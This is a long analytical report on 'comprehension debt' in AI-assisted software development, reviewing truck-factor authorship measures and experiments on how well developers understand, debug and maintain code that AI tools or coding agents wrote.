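Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub. It was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%, so about two thirds of the projects seemed to depend on one or two people. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 before they excluded thousands of short installation recipes, and 2 afterward.

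The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the results were right. Among projects that gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main authors, but 53% agreed at least partly that losing these people would cause trouble. The main author of one project, Homebrew-Cask, had already left, and a remaining developer said this had caused no trouble because the project had thorough documentation and people ready to teach newcomers the rules. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) still used this algorithm, partly because it had done best in a comparison of three.

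The measure had weaknesses before anyone used coding agents. The original formula explained only a quarter of the variation in developers' ratings, even with an extra term for how much they had recently viewed and edited the code. Some developers in the GitHub survey objected that automatically generated code had distorted the list of authors. Wilson questioned how well file changes capture the distribution of knowledge, but had no better measure.

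### Ten files, with and without an agent

Suppose the ticket program has ten files and three developers. In a version written by hand, Ana wrote four of the files, Ben wrote three and Cara wrote three, each working alone. If Ana leaves, six files still have an author. If Ben leaves too, only three do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 2.

In another version, Ben and Cara have written two files each, and an agent has written the other six. Ana merges those six under her own name without reading them, so the algorithm counts her as their author. Without her, only four of the ten files have an author, so the truck factor is 1. This is a misleading warning against losing Ana, because she never knew the six files and would take no knowledge of them with her. Even while all three developers are still there, only four files have anyone who understands them. If the algorithm counted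 only people who understand the files, it would stop before removing anybody, and the truck factor would be 0.

If the three developers share the merging, even the warning disappears. Suppose Ana merges four of the agent's files, and Ben and Cara merge one each. The authorship record then looks the same as it does for the hand-written version.

| Version | Files with Ana, Ben and Cara as author | Truck factor | Files somebody understands |
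|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote all ten files | 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent wrote six, Ana merged them | 6, 2, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent wrote six, all three merged them | 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 4 |

Larger teams can get a more misleading result. If an agent writes all ten files and ten developers merge one each, the truck factor is 6. That is higher than in three quarters of the projects Avelino and colleagues studied, but nobody may have read any of the code.

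An obvious correction is to stop giving people credit for code that AI wrote. Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. They collected source files on GitHub that linked to ChatGPT conversations, compared the files with the conversations, and put the average share of copied code at 39%. They then removed 39% of the lines that developers had added in some files of 24 well-known projects, varying the share of affected files from 10% to 50%. Of the 120 truck factors they recalculated, 86 fell and one rose. The median drop was two developers.

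This shows that the truck factor depends on how one credits AI's work. Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and did not test what anyone knew, so their results don't show that the lower figures are more accurate. In the ten-file example, removing all credit for the agent's files gives the right answer, 0, if Ana merged them without reading them. If she had studied all six closely, the right answer would be 1, and removing the credit would give too low a figure.

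### Wheeler's case against the whole family of measures

Wheeler argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that no such correction can work. All these measures rest on the inference that whoever wrote a piece of code understands it. But people can merge an agent's code without understanding it, so the recorded author may understand it fully, partly or not at all. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor and related measures are invalid for AI-generated code, not just less accurate.

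Wheeler argues that weighting the record differently would not reveal whether a person understands the code, because the record no longer contains that information. This applies to giving more credit for thorough reviews or time spent with the code, subtracting the agent's lines, and ignoring merges that happened too quickly for anyone to have read the change. A team would have to test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict what the program will do with a new input, find where a change belongs, or explain a design decision. Wheeler leaves the design of such a measure for a whole team as an open problem, and warns that people could learn to perform well on it without understanding much.

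The ten-file example supports part of this. The first and third rows of the table have the same authorship record but very different amounts of knowledge, so no formula that uses only this record can tell them apart.

But authorship and understanding could still be related, just as height helps to predict weight even though some tall people are light. Before coding agents existed, the authorship formula already left three quarters of the variation in developers' ratings unexplained, so a developer could have a high score and poor knowledge then too. If that possibility were enough to invalidate the measure, it would have been invalid in 2009. Wheeler offers no data on how much weaker the relationship has become, which is the important question.

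Some of it probably remains. A person who prompts an agent knows what they asked for, roughly when the code arrived and often what went wrong on the way. In an experiment from Rostock, people understood code better if they had prompted for it than if they had never seen it. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers can explain 90% of the files they wrote by hand, 40% of the files they had an agent write and 5% of the files they never touched. A truck factor that treats the first two groups alike would badly overstate what the team knows. But a developer who needs help with an agent-written file should still start with the person who merged it, because in this example that person is eight times as likely to be able to explain it as someone who never touched it.

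Wheeler's rejection of reweighting is too broad. Subtracting an agent's lines uses only the authorship record, but the time someone spent reading a file and the questions they asked in review are also evidence of what they did with the code. Fritz and colleagues combined such evidence with authorship in a single score, which picked a different expert from a simple authorship count in 21 packages (groups of related code). When they asked developers who knew these packages best, the answers matched the combined score in 34 of 69 cases and the authorship count in 17. The sample was very small, and a file can stay open on a screen while nobody reads it. Still, combining the evidence did improve the estimate, and it may do the same for agent-written code.

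### How to test the claim

Wheeler proposes a test based on incidents, the unexpected failures that a team has to repair in a running system. If the argument is right, some AI-heavy systems will have a healthy truck factor even though their developers do badly on a direct measure of understanding. These teams should take longer to resolve a new kind of incident, pass it on to others more often, and have more first repairs fail. Only the direct measure would predict these problems. Wheeler would accept that the argument is wrong if the truck factor still predicted incident outcomes on AI-heavy systems as well as it did before.

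As Wheeler acknowledges, nobody can run the full test until a direct measure exists for whole teams. The survey behind the truck factor also does not establish that it ever predicted how quickly teams resolve incidents. The survey asked developers for their opinion of the truck factor, and barely half of the clear answers supported it. If the truck factor turned out to predict nothing on AI-heavy systems, researchers would need the same figures for older, hand-written systems before they could blame AI.

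Researchers could run a smaller test now by repeating the 2009 study with a team that uses agents, picking pieces of code at random and comparing hand-written with agent-written ones. They could also replace the self-ratings with Gorman's exercise, which asks developers what the code will do in a given case. In the original formula, creating a piece of code raised a developer's rating by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. If the increase for agent-written code were near zero, Wheeler would be right about the central claim, and if it were 0.5, the old measures would need new weights.

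### How far an agent resembles a departed colleague

If an agent is treated as the author of a file it wrote, the file is abandoned by the definition used at Avaya and Chrome as soon as the session ends, because its author has gone. The team is left with the code and any notes, as it would be after a resignation. The turnover studies suggest that such a file may sit untouched for years, and that when somebody has to change it, the job will probably go to an experienced developer who knows the code around it. If agents wrote that code too, the team may have no such developer.

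The resemblance is weaker in how the author leaves. Robillard, in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies about how they lose knowledge when colleagues leave. DX's summary of the study, *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, points out that the truck factor assumes people leave suddenly and completely. Many instead give notice, hand over their work, or move to another team and stay within reach. An agent's memory does end suddenly and completely, but the team knows when this will happen and can ask the agent for its reasons beforehand, which it could not do with a colleague lost without warning.

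A team can also call an agent back at any hour for little money. The agent won't remember its earlier work and has to read the file as a newcomer would, though much faster than a person. A former colleague is harder to reach and also forgets. According to the forgetting curve, a developer who committed to a file once has forgotten three quarters of it after three months. But the colleague may still remember that the team tried a simpler design first and why it failed, which an agent can learn only if somebody recorded it.

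When an agent's session ends, the developer who gave it instructions is normally still on the team and knows at least what the code was supposed to do, whereas a programmer's resignation may leave nobody who was there when the code was written. The developer's knowledge still fades over time, and the company loses it if the developer leaves. If Ana resigns, the team will have six files that she merged unread and nobody who remembers what the theater had asked for.

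## Experiments on whether people understand code AI wrote for them

The version history can't show how much Ana knows about the six files she merged. Researchers can measure this kind of knowledge by having people produce code with and without AI and then testing them on it. Six such experiments appeared between November 2025 and November 2026. In four, people who had used AI, or a more capable AI tool, did worse on at least part of the test. In the other two, there was no overall difference.

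### Searching for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested people on code they had just produced themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, and each was given three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each person solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant (Qwen3-32B, run on the researchers' own hardware), and only read the description of the third. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Participants didn't know they would be tested on their understanding.

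Each participant's two solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. An experimenter then planted four errors in each solution, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, and the participant had to find them by reading the code. For the third task, participants searched for five errors in a prepared solution they had never seen.

| Code | Errors found | Length of search | Estimated seconds per error |
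|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the chat assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. The raw averages were higher (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds), partly because a few searches were very slow. People were clearly better at searching code they had prompted for than code they had never seen. The difference between handwritten and prompted code is less certain. People needed an estimated 22% less time per error in code they had written by hand, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 38% less.

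Some of this advantage came from remembering particular lines. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the prompted code. Five participants also thought the mistakes they made while programming had taught them where to look.

Among the prompted solutions, searches were slower when more of the final code came from the assistant and when the participant had copied more of the task description into the prompts. When both were true, searches were slower than the separate effects would predict. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with AI tools were also slower. This analysis was unplanned and doesn't show that copying caused the slower searches, since a participant in a hurry might both copy more and search less carefully.

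Before the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood their two solutions. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated the handwritten one higher, and three rated the prompted one higher. The ratings were informative, since each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error. In the interviews afterward, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described stopping once the tests passed.

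### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds lost

Participants took an average of 24 minutes and 41 seconds to program a solution by hand and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the assistant, a saving of 10 minutes and 10 seconds. The later search took 30 seconds longer when they had used the assistant. At that rate, a developer could search the same method about 20 times before losing the time saved.

But people were also 8.5 percentage points more likely to miss each planted error in the prompted code. Suppose a missed error adds half an hour of work later (an invented figure). The extra risk then adds an average of 153 seconds per planted error (8.5% of 1,800 seconds), which cancels the ten-minute saving after about four errors. If a missed error adds a whole working day, the extra risk from a single planted error outweighs the ten minutes. Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends much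 more on how much work a missed error adds than on the 30 seconds.

The ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't apply to large systems either. Participants searched a single method, with its description beside it, and knew that it contained errors. A developer whose program has just failed may spend most of the time finding the right method. The time saved by prompting grows roughly in proportion to the number of methods, but many faults arise from how methods work together, so somebody has to know which ones interact. A program with 100 methods has 4,950 possible pairs, although most of them never interact.

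Participants searched their code in the same session they produced it in, and the ratio could rise or fall as time passes. A developer who has completely forgotten a prompted method is much like the participants who had never seen theirs, who needed 125 seconds longer than people searching their own fresh code. At that rate, about five searches would use up the time saved, instead of 20. But developers also forget handwritten code, so after a year the difference between prompted and handwritten code might be small.

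### An agent compared with a restricted chatbot

Participants in that experiment still had to place the assistant's code in the program themselves, a step that a coding agent also takes over. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only short text or generic snippets of at most five lines, so students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment had no group without AI.

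The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Another model, GPT-5.2, tailored the questions to each student's program.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
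| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the second type of question, students who guessed would be right half the time, so the agent group barely recognized its own code. A working developer can open the file, so this is less worrying than the result in the third row, where the agent group was much worse at saying what a snippet was for even though the students could see it.

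The fourth row shows no loss. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how their website behaves. The first explanation is doubtful, since the chatbot group did worst on this type of question. Students may also have worked out the answer from the snippet and their general knowledge of web pages. In that case, the agent group lacked knowledge of its own program but could still reason about code in front of it, which would limit the harm from not knowing the program.

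The students then had 20 minutes to extend the game by adding another way of winning, coloring the symbols and adding a reset button. Both groups had to use the restricted chatbot. The former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues explain this result by two opposing effects. In their statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points because it started from more complete code and lost about 20 because it understood the code less well. Neither factor explains the remaining 6 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

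This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers could randomly assign the tools but not students' understanding, so students who tried harder may have both learned more and done better on the extension.

Within the agent group, students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully scored higher on questions about their code. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. Six others at least once sent a new prompt without reviewing the previous edit, which was then accepted automatically, and they averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment (71% against 60%), but review habits were still related to understanding when the researchers allowed for this. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. One student who used the agent reported, "I didn't have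 to think at all," and about four in five prompts to the agent just copied the task's requirements.

Two other differences between the groups could explain the gap in understanding. The agent group's main program files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for the chatbot group, so the agent group had more to remember. The researchers did not rule out this explanation. The chatbot group also completed less of the game, which might have led to easier questions. That explanation looks weak, because how much of the game students had completed barely predicted how well they understood it.

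Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups students' ratings matched their test scores fairly well. Agent users still preferred the agent for new tasks. So they knew they had given up some understanding, and they thought the speed was worth it.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how well developers learn a new tool while AI helps them use it. Their 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programs, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run.

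Participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for those who had used AI on the coding task and 67% for those who hadn't. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. Unlike the participants in Rostock, these developers knew a test would follow, though the instructions also told them to work as fast as possible.

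Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
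| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People in the top three rows did about as well as those without AI. The first and fourth patterns are nearly the same until the code works, but then the two people in the first asked questions about it and the four in the fourth moved on. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own way of working, and developers who ask good questions may be better at learning, so the table doesn't show that a person who delegates would reach 86% by adding a few questions.

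Errors may account for part of the gap between participants who used AI and those who didn't. The typical participant without AI made three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs tasks, which the quiz tested, and participants without AI had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. The AI users who asked only about concepts also made many errors and fixed them on their own.

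Everybody in this experiment took the same quiz about Trio, and no question concerned the participant's own program. The results are often cited as evidence of comprehension debt, but knowing a library is slightly different from understanding a program that uses it. Suppose the theater's ticket program uses Trio to print one customer's tickets while it serves the next. A developer who knows Trio well may still have no idea why school groups are missing from the program. The two kinds of knowledge do overlap. If repairing the printing is part of the job, a developer who knows every pricing rule but can't fix the printing when it stops halfway has comprehension debt. But unlike knowledge of one program's design, knowledge of a library is useful in every program that uses it.

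### What people remember two days later

In a similar experiment with beginners, the difference lasted two days. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analyzed data from 55 computer science students at the University of New South Wales who had half an hour to complete three functions in C. Of the students, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and the other 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming tasks, compared with 69% for the Google group.

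The order reversed when the students answered ten questions from memory about their solutions and the programming ideas involved. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the group without AI scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The researchers found no difference in how quickly the groups forgot; the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with.

For one question, students had to recall a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of the group without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the 26 others. On average, ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% for the others.

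It's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the AI and how much to time, because the group without AI spent 50% longer on the tasks (24 minutes, against 16 for the ChatGPT group) and so had more time to absorb the material. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for this, which is reasonable because saving time is one of the tool's effects. They also cite an earlier study in which beginners learning Python performed better with AI help, with no significant effect on retention either immediately or a week later, so the loss isn't inevitable even among beginners.

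### Two experiments without an overall difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested how well people understood existing code after adding features to it. Fifteen graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar sports website of 3,818 lines, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor. They had 30 minutes for each feature and then answered eight questions about the surrounding code, such as which function to examine if a form failed to reset. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their understanding did not change significantly (p = 0.59).

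All the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the website somewhat by the time they could use Copilot. This practice should have raised their second score, though tiredness after the first task could have lowered it. The result is consistent with Copilot having no effect on understanding, but also with Copilot causing a moderate loss that practice offset.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 21 students to work with or without AI. They also used the most realistic program of the six experiments, an online shop with 234 front-end files and 13 back-end files. The students first had to add user registration, which required changing at least five files. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o and the other only the ordinary web. Everyone then built a similar login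 feature with no outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered questions about the code.

The groups with and without AI did not differ greatly in understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hid large differences between people, whom they sorted into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. A second type understood the problem and made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. AI-steered developers finished quickly with ChatGPT but struggled without it and understood little.

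This classification is a useful description, but it is weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding. The researchers derived the types from the same recordings, results and questionnaires that they then used to compare the types. If poor understanding helped to place people in the third type, that group would show poor understanding whether or not relying on AI caused it.

The lack of an overall difference is also weak evidence. If AI reduced understanding in this setting as much as it reduced quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a study with 21 people in two groups would detect the effect only about one time in three.

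### Activity matters more than typing

These results conflict less than they seem to. The two experiments that found no overall difference were the smallest, and both averaged over people who worked in very different ways. In most of the experiments, the AI users who did more with the code also understood more of it. In the sports website experiment, Qiao and colleagues found that students who understood more went back to look at code right after writing code 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. This fits the results for students who reviewed the agent's work file by file and for developers who asked how the generated code worked.

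Typing the code seems to matter much less. Shen and Tamkin compared nine AI users who pasted the assistant's code with nine who typed it out by hand. Those who typed it out took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. Copying code doesn't involve choosing a design or working out why something fails, which are the parts of programming that Naur's account suggests would matter.

Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long but scored differently, so time alone doesn't explain their results. Their slowest AI users, who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code, learned the least. A longer session might still explain the results from New South Wales.

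The main weakness of this explanation is that no experimenter assigned people to use the same tool actively or passively. Better programmers may look at code more often because they already understand it. Balepur and colleagues came closest to a proper test by randomly choosing which students had to write the program themselves. But the chatbot those students used also gave much less help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being active.

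A better test would give everyone the same agent and the same generated program, and require a random half to predict what the program does before accepting it. If predicting closed most of the gap in understanding, developers could keep much of the speed without losing much knowledge. If it didn't, writing the code would matter for understanding it.

Being active also takes effort and doesn't always help. One of Bergh and Vassar's students asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints. The conversation kept repeating itself without making progress, and the student ran out of time on the second of the three tasks.

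### How far the results apply

The tools in these experiments are less capable than current ones. Qwen3-32B failed the grading task in all ten of the researchers' trials when they gave it only the description and a single attempt. Participants therefore often had to correct its code, which probably taught them something. A current model would more often get such a task right on the first attempt, leaving people less reason to study the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could also improve understanding, by producing code closer to what the developer expected. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less from the person. Only Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, and they had no group that worked without AI.

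Most participants were students, many working for course credit or a small payment, and they had no reason to expect to maintain the code for years. A professional who has to fix the program when it fails may study it more carefully, though one with many other changes to approve may not. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly working programmers and still learned less with AI, so the effect isn't limited to students. But they also had no stake in the code after the session.

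The tasks were also too small to test much of what a team needs to know. Even in the online shop, participants had at most two hours per task. Nobody had to recall why colleagues had rejected another design or which customer had asked for an exception, because the programs had no such history. Each experiment tested people individually, so none shows whether a team makes up for what one member doesn't know. A different experiment, *Echoes of AI*, examined what happens when new developers take over AI-assisted code.

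Participants answered questions about the code at most 48 hours after writing it, whereas open-source developers seem to take 45 days to forget half of a file they worked on once. No experiment has followed developers for that long, so it is unknown whether the gap in understanding between prompted and handwritten code grows, shrinks or disappears by the time most repairs are needed.

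## Experiments on changing and debugging AI-assisted code later

Developers often have to change a colleague's code, which may be easier or harder if the colleague used AI to write it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a program, and a second group then built on the results. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterward.

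The program was a Java web application of about 2,500 lines for finding recipes. The phase 1 feature involved searching by time, and the phase 2 feature added cost. In phase 1, developers using AI tools of their choice, most often GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, produced 39 solutions, and developers working without AI produced 37. In phase 2, 75 new developers each extended one of these solutions by hand. The researchers randomly chose who received AI-assisted code.

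| Phase 2 result | AI-assisted code (40 developers) | Code written without AI (35 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Test coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The quality score, CodeHealth, deducts points for more than 25 patterns that make code harder to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, but completion time doesn't depend on that metric.

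Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable effects of different sizes are. They estimated that the next developer needed 12.6% less time when the first developer was a habitual AI user, with a 95% interval from 45% less to 33% more. The probability of any time saving was 76%, but it fell below 40% when the analysis started from a pessimistic assumption about AI. Code quality was an estimated 0.10 points higher when a habitual AI user had written the first version with AI, and this small advantage remained under every starting assumption.

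The two groups' code got worse in different ways. Of the developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made a complex method more complex, compared with 31% of the others. But they also removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%) and were less likely to pass many separate numbers and pieces of text between methods.

### What the experiment could have missed

The interval for completion time does not rule out a substantial slowdown. If each task takes three hours when nobody uses AI, extending a habitual AI user's code could take anywhere from 1 hour 39 minutes to about 4 hours. Habitual AI users saved more than half their time in phase 1, or at least 100 minutes of the three hours. At the slow end of the interval, each later change takes an extra hour, so two changes would cancel that saving. At the center of the interval, the later developers save time too. The phase 1 saving is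 also uncertain, because only developers who already liked AI tools used them.

Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 developers in phase 2 but had 75. With that number, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 57% chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation. They conclude that their results rule out large effects but not small or moderate ones.

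The experiment could easily have missed a moderate burden from AI, because it couldn't clearly detect even the effect of the first developer's skill on completion times. Code by advanced Java programmers should be easier to extend than code by beginners. The estimated time saving was 28%, but this was also uncertain, with an interval from 58% less time to 13% more.

One reason is that participants spent much of the time on work that had little to do with the code. Many had to learn unfamiliar Java tools or set up their computers. One developer, who took an hour and a half in total, thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. About half did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers mostly had to rely on participants' estimates of the time.

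Only a third of the 225 developers assigned to phase 2 submitted a working solution. If confusing code made some of them give up, their difficulties don't appear in the completion times.

The program was also small, and most AI users added little to it. They added a median of 123 lines, against 166 for developers without AI. But four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. Borg and colleagues worry more about this kind of growth than about the quality of individual files, since people have to navigate all the code even if each file is tidy.

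### A newcomer starts without understanding either way

These results don't contradict the experiments in which AI users understood their own code less well. Everyone in phase 2 was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. The experiment therefore compared the code itself and did not measure what its original authors had learned.

Suppose Ana wrote one part of the theater's ticket program by hand and another with AI. Ben has seen neither part. Ana and Ben each have to make a similar change to both parts.

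| Who makes the change | Code Ana wrote by hand | Code Ana wrote with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 min | 90 min |
| Ben | 150 min | 150 min |

Borg and colleagues measured the times of developers like Ben, who are new to the code. Comprehension debt affects Ana's time instead, because she has learned less about the part that AI helped her write. In this example, it adds 30 minutes if Ana makes the change and nothing if Ben does. AI could even make Ben's work easier. Borg and colleagues suspect that it steers developers toward standard ways of writing code, which a newcomer would find less surprising.

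In a real team, Ben could also ask Ana how the code works, and her answers might be less useful for the part she wrote with AI. The experiment excluded this because phase 2 developers did not know who had written the code they were given. In the student experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which found no clear overall difference, people extended their own programs, but within the same session. A fuller test would bring back half of the original developers after a few months, give the other half's code to newcomers, and compare all four cases in the table.

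### When another agent makes the next change

The data for *Echoes of AI* come from late 2024, before coding agents were common. The researchers saw no participant hand the whole phase 1 task to an agent. More recent experiments have tested agent-written code, but in the largest of these, agents also make the later changes.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of selected functions from real programs and had agents write new ones, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to fix a bug, add a feature or reorganize code, starting from either the agent's version or the human original. Agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of AI model and task collection, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. Small differences in how the code checked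 its input and handled errors predicted failures better than standard measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which generally did not explain them.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

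When agents built on their own earlier code, that code already failed tests for an earlier task in 68% of cases. In one project, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting text into lines, reused it in the next task, and failed both. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code had passed all the earlier tests, their success rate on the new task was only 1.4 points lower than when they started from the developers' code, with an interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

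Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from failures that nobody repaired, not from code that is harder to build on. This seems to conflict with the drops Patel and colleagues found in code that had passed its tests. But their average drop for bug fixes was about 4 points, close to the edge of the interval. They also used older models, and the tests may have missed faults that mattered later. Both sets of results are compatible with a small disadvantage in agent-written code that works.

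In the human experiment, Borg and colleagues excluded phase 1 solutions that failed their acceptance tests, so nobody in phase 2 inherited code already known to be broken. A developer who takes over an agent's work may inherit broken code, particularly if the person who merged it had not read it.

Agents are also imperfect stand-ins for people. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, every task began in a new session, so the agent remembered no more about its own code than about the developers' code, and a shortage of human knowledge could not affect the results. Agents may also handle messy code differently than people do. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a 2026 experiment with 33 tasks, cleaner code did not change agents' completion rates but reduced the footprint of their work. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend agent-written code but decided against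 it because they would have had to recruit many developers.

Balepur and colleagues cite two maintainability studies. Ottenhof and colleagues studied how agents reorganize code, and Huang and colleagues studied how reviewers respond to AI-generated pull requests. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) sets out a study of agent-written code over successive releases, and still describes the long-term effects on maintainability as "insufficiently understood".

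### Planted errors and natural ones

A further difficulty with debugging experiments is that the errors researchers plant may be easier to fix than the ones AI makes by itself. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming exercise in which students worked with AI-generated code that sometimes contained planted bugs. Students fixed these immediately in as many as 90% of cases, much more often than they did the AI's own bugs. The planted bugs were in code that was otherwise nearly correct, so a small edit was enough. The AI's own bugs more often meant that it had built something other than what the task required, and students tended to respond with a new prompt.

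In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people searched for planted errors such as a reversed condition, which someone can often spot by reading a few lines closely. To notice that a ticket program has applied the children's discount to the wrong performances, a developer also has to know what the theater wanted. The search times from that experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how long it takes to find errors that depend on such knowledge. The students in the exercise also found AI-generated code harder to understand than code they had written themselves, but this was their own impression and not a test of their understanding.

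### Developers working on code they know

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much time AI saves developers who already know a program well. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks in advance for their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to speed them up (Fortune), and they thought it was doing so (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

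The trial did not measure what the developers understood or how easy their code was to change later. It still matters for comprehension debt, because a developer who works more slowly with AI and also learns less takes on that debt without saving any time. If the work feels faster, the developer may not notice.

The 19% slowdown describes early-2025 tools and is no longer a good guide to current ones. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because many developers no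 longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then saves 10 of the 40 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the experiment, AI saves only 4 of the remaining 28 hours, or 14%. The experiment would produce this lower figure even if the developer recorded every hour correctly.

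Some developers worked on other things while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to record accurately how long a single task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some people.

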